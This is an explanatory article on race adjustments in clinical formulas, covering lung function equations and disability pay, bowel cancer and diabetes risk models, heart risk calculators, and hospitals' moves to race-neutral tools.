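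In an invented example, two military veterans of the same age and height, one Black and one white, each blow out 2.8 litres of air in the first second. Under the old equations, the expected amount is 3.4 litres for the Black veteran and 4.0 for the white one, so they score 82% and 70%. Under the new equations, the expected amount is 3.8 litres for both, and both score 74%. The Department of Veterans Affairs pays nothing for a score above 80%, a small pension for 71% to 80%, and a larger one for 56% to 70%. If their other results are normal, the Black veteran gains about $2,000 a year from the change and the white veteran loses about $4,100.

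Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated such effects for the whole United States, using lung tests from several large health surveys. The table shows how the totals would change if everyone switched to the new equations:

| | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| People whose lungs seem to hold or move too little air, without a blockage | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| People whose lungs could disqualify them from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
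| People with a moderate or severe rating for injury compensation | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

The same change that brings a Black worker more compensation for damaged lungs could also disqualify him from a job. It can affect treatment too. Diao and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons shown results from the new equations were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients. That could spare a patient with weak lungs a dangerous operation, or deny another patient the chance of a cure.

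The job figures include many people who will never apply to be firefighters. The payment figures are also uncertain, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

Despite these large shifts, the old and new equations predicted breathing problems, hospital admission and death almost equally well. This is possible because accuracy was measured by how well the equations ranked people from the healthiest lungs to the sickest, whereas a pension or a job depends on which side of a cut-off someone falls. At the usual cut-off for low lung function, the new equations flagged more of the Black patients who were ill, but also more who were not. Among white patients, they flagged fewer of both. Nobody yet knows how many of the new diagnoses are correct.

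Some specialists therefore think the cut-offs need as much attention as the equations. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, argue that every set of reference equations has limits and that the profession should re-examine decisions based on thresholds. A patient whose score rises from 79% one year to 81% the next may lose a pension even though their condition has hardly changed.

### When records are worse for one group

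The kidney and lung formulas made Black patients look healthier, and so did leaving race out of a formula for bowel cancer. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, followed 77,836 Black and white adults, most of them recruited at community health centres in the American South. (Obermeyer also led the study of the hospital software that mistook low spending for good health.)

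Having a parent, brother or sister with bowel cancer normally raises a person's risk, so doctors use family history to decide whom to screen. But this history helps only if patients know about their relatives' illnesses and someone records them. In this study, 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of bowel cancer, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants were slightly more likely to develop the disease. Black participants were also more likely to say they did not know their family history.

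A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% for white participants but made no measurable difference for Black participants. A model without race has to use one figure for everyone, which in this case was 26%. It therefore gave too little weight to family history for white participants and too much for Black participants, and it lowered its risk estimate too much when a Black participant reported no family history.

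Adding race let the model treat family history differently in each group, and its predictions then matched actual cancer rates better in both. The Black share of the half ranked as higher risk rose from 66% to 74%. If a clinic had screened only that half, some Black patients would have missed a test when race was left out. The main gain was in calibration, since the model's ability to rank Black participants by risk hardly improved, from 0.608 to 0.611 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

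Missing family histories probably explain only part of this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Black patients have a family history that doubles their risk from 1% to 2%, but only 50 of them have it in their files. On average, one of those 50 would get cancer (2%), as would ten of the other 950 (about 1.05%). Patients with a recorded history would still have nearly twice the risk of the others, whereas the study found no difference. Some of the reported histories may have been wrong, or other causes of cancer may have mattered more. Zink and colleagues accept that other effects may contribute, though their results held up when they adjusted for income, education and insurance.

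### How often race changes the decision

A more accurate prediction helps a patient only if it leads to a different decision. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with national survey data on about 18,000 adults, comparing a model based on age and body mass index with one that also included race and ethnicity.

The model without race badly misestimated risk for some groups. Asian Americans whom it gave a 1% risk of diabetes actually had the disease about 2% of the time. Doctors recommend screening above a risk of about 1.5%, so these patients would have missed a test they should have had. Yet 84% of Asian patients received the same recommendation from the models with and without race, as did 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients. Most people's estimated risk was far enough from 1.5% that adding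 race did not move it across that threshold.

The people whose recommendation changed stood to gain or lose little. Suppose a screening test costs $100, including the patient's time, and finding a case of diabetes is worth $7,000. At a risk of 1.43%, the expected benefit is also $100, so it makes no difference whether the patient has the test. At 1.6%, the expected benefit is $112, so a patient who misses the test loses only $12 on average. Coots and colleagues calculated that including race was worth about $1.50 per person overall and almost $8 per Asian person. They concluded that a gain this small might not be worth it if using race made patients trust their doctors less.

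*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025) found the same pattern for other diseases. The decision stayed the same for 98% of people for heart disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer. The study averaged the predictions of existing models across racial groups instead of training new models without race, and it assumed that the existing models were accurate. The figures therefore illustrate the principle more than they measure the effect of any real formula.

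The argument is weaker when there is not enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. If only the quarter of patients at highest risk could have statins, drugs that help prevent heart disease, the cut-off would rise from a 7.5% risk to 12%. Patients just below 12% would then lose a treatment that was clearly worth having. In this scenario, including race benefited Black patients far more, by the equivalent of giving 80 more people in every 10,000 the treatment they needed, free of cost and side effects. Without a shortage, no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

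Donated kidneys are scarce too, which helps explain why a multiplier of 1.159 did so much harm. A doctor deciding whether to offer a cheap blood test can usually leave race out without much loss, but a hospital rationing treatment should check how leaving it out affects each group.

### Measuring the cause instead

Opponents of using race in medical formulas argue that it stands in for other factors, such as poverty, diet, air pollution, insurance or particular genes. A wealthy Black lawyer and a poor Black farm worker may have little in common medically, but a formula that includes race adjusts their results by the same amount. If doctors measured those factors directly, each patient's prediction would be based on their own circumstances and genes.

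The economist Charles Manski argues against dropping race before doctors have those measurements. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), he reasons that a fact can improve a prediction without causing the illness, and that patients are worse off whenever leaving it out leads to a worse treatment decision. He accepts that knowing patients' DNA and surroundings might make race irrelevant. He also writes that he knew of no research on how many Americans object to doctors using race in this way.

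In March 2026 the main American heart organisations adopted PREVENT, a new formula for heart disease risk, in place of a 2013 calculator that used the patient's race. PREVENT is an attempt to measure causes, and uses facts such as kidney health, diabetes and postcode instead of race. LaShyra Nolen, a hospital doctor in Boston, welcomes the change in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026). She describes having to guess or ask a patient's race at the end of a visit because the old calculator required it.

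Nolen writes that the science seemed to become more accurate once race was removed, but PREVENT's newer data and extra medical facts could explain the improvement on their own. PREVENT draws on the records of about 6 million people, whereas the old calculator relied on studies that enrolled patients between 1968 and 1990. A postcode can also be a proxy for race, although it may carry information about a patient's neighbourhood that race does not.

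Direct measurement has not always worked. When Coots and colleagues added income, insurance, family history, waist size and access to food to their diabetes model without race, its predictions were still wrong for the same groups. Either they had not measured the right causes, or they had measured them poorly. Cystatin C is a better example of direct measurement because muscle affects it much less than the test it replaces.

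Including race does not always make a model more accurate either. A model can learn doctors' past mistakes from it, as with the X-ray models. A broad label such as "Asian" also raises the predicted diabetes risk of Chinese and Indian patients by the same amount, although their actual risks differ.

### How far the change has gone

*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a 6 November 2026 update from the health policy research group KFF, reports that more and more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that use race. The kidney formula changed fastest. By late October 2022, the race-free 2021 version accounted for 70% of recent laboratory reports in one database covering 167 million American patients.

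Hospitals have also removed race from other tools. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, now uses a version without race of a calculator that estimates whether a woman can safely give birth vaginally after a caesarean. It says the earlier version rated Black and Hispanic women 20% less likely to succeed than white women. In Philadelphia, a coalition of health systems removed race from this calculator, the kidney and lung tests, and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 patients received kidney transplants in 2023 after the coalition's corrections.

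Lung tests have been slower to change. The Digital Medicine Society found that five of the eight New York institutions that chose to work on them were still planning the switch to race-neutral equations in 2024. The American Medical Association's guides, which most states use to assess injured workers, still recommended race-based lung equations in 2025, though Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* says the next update will remove them. Workers whose claims failed under the old equations may still be owed money, but unlike the transplant candidates, they have no national scheme to correct their records.

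Some treatment advice still depends on race. Nolen notes that American guidelines on high blood pressure dropped separate advice for Black patients in 2025, but that some doctors have not changed what they prescribe. Guidelines on heart failure still include race.

### Why hospitals still need to record race

A hospital that takes race out of a formula still needs race in its records to find out whom the change helped. The transplant network's monitoring plan, in a report from OPTN (2024), tracks how many Black candidates join the list before they need dialysis, how long they wait and how many die waiting. Without racial labels, the network could not have identified the patients it owed waiting time, and nobody could have shown that transplants for Black candidates rose. The kidney formula is now group-blind, but the network had to use race to repair the harm from the old one, because only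 Black patients' scores had included the multiplier.

In July 2025, Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity in some of its data, which affected its ratings of dialysis centres. Medicare rates each centre by comparing its patients' deaths with the number it would expect, and race used to be part of that calculation. For example, if 20 patients died at a centre where the old calculation expected 20 deaths and the new one expected 18, the centre would now appear to have 11% too many deaths, although its care had not changed. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) found that thousands of centres could seem better or worse for this reason, and patients may use the ratings to decide where to go for treatment.
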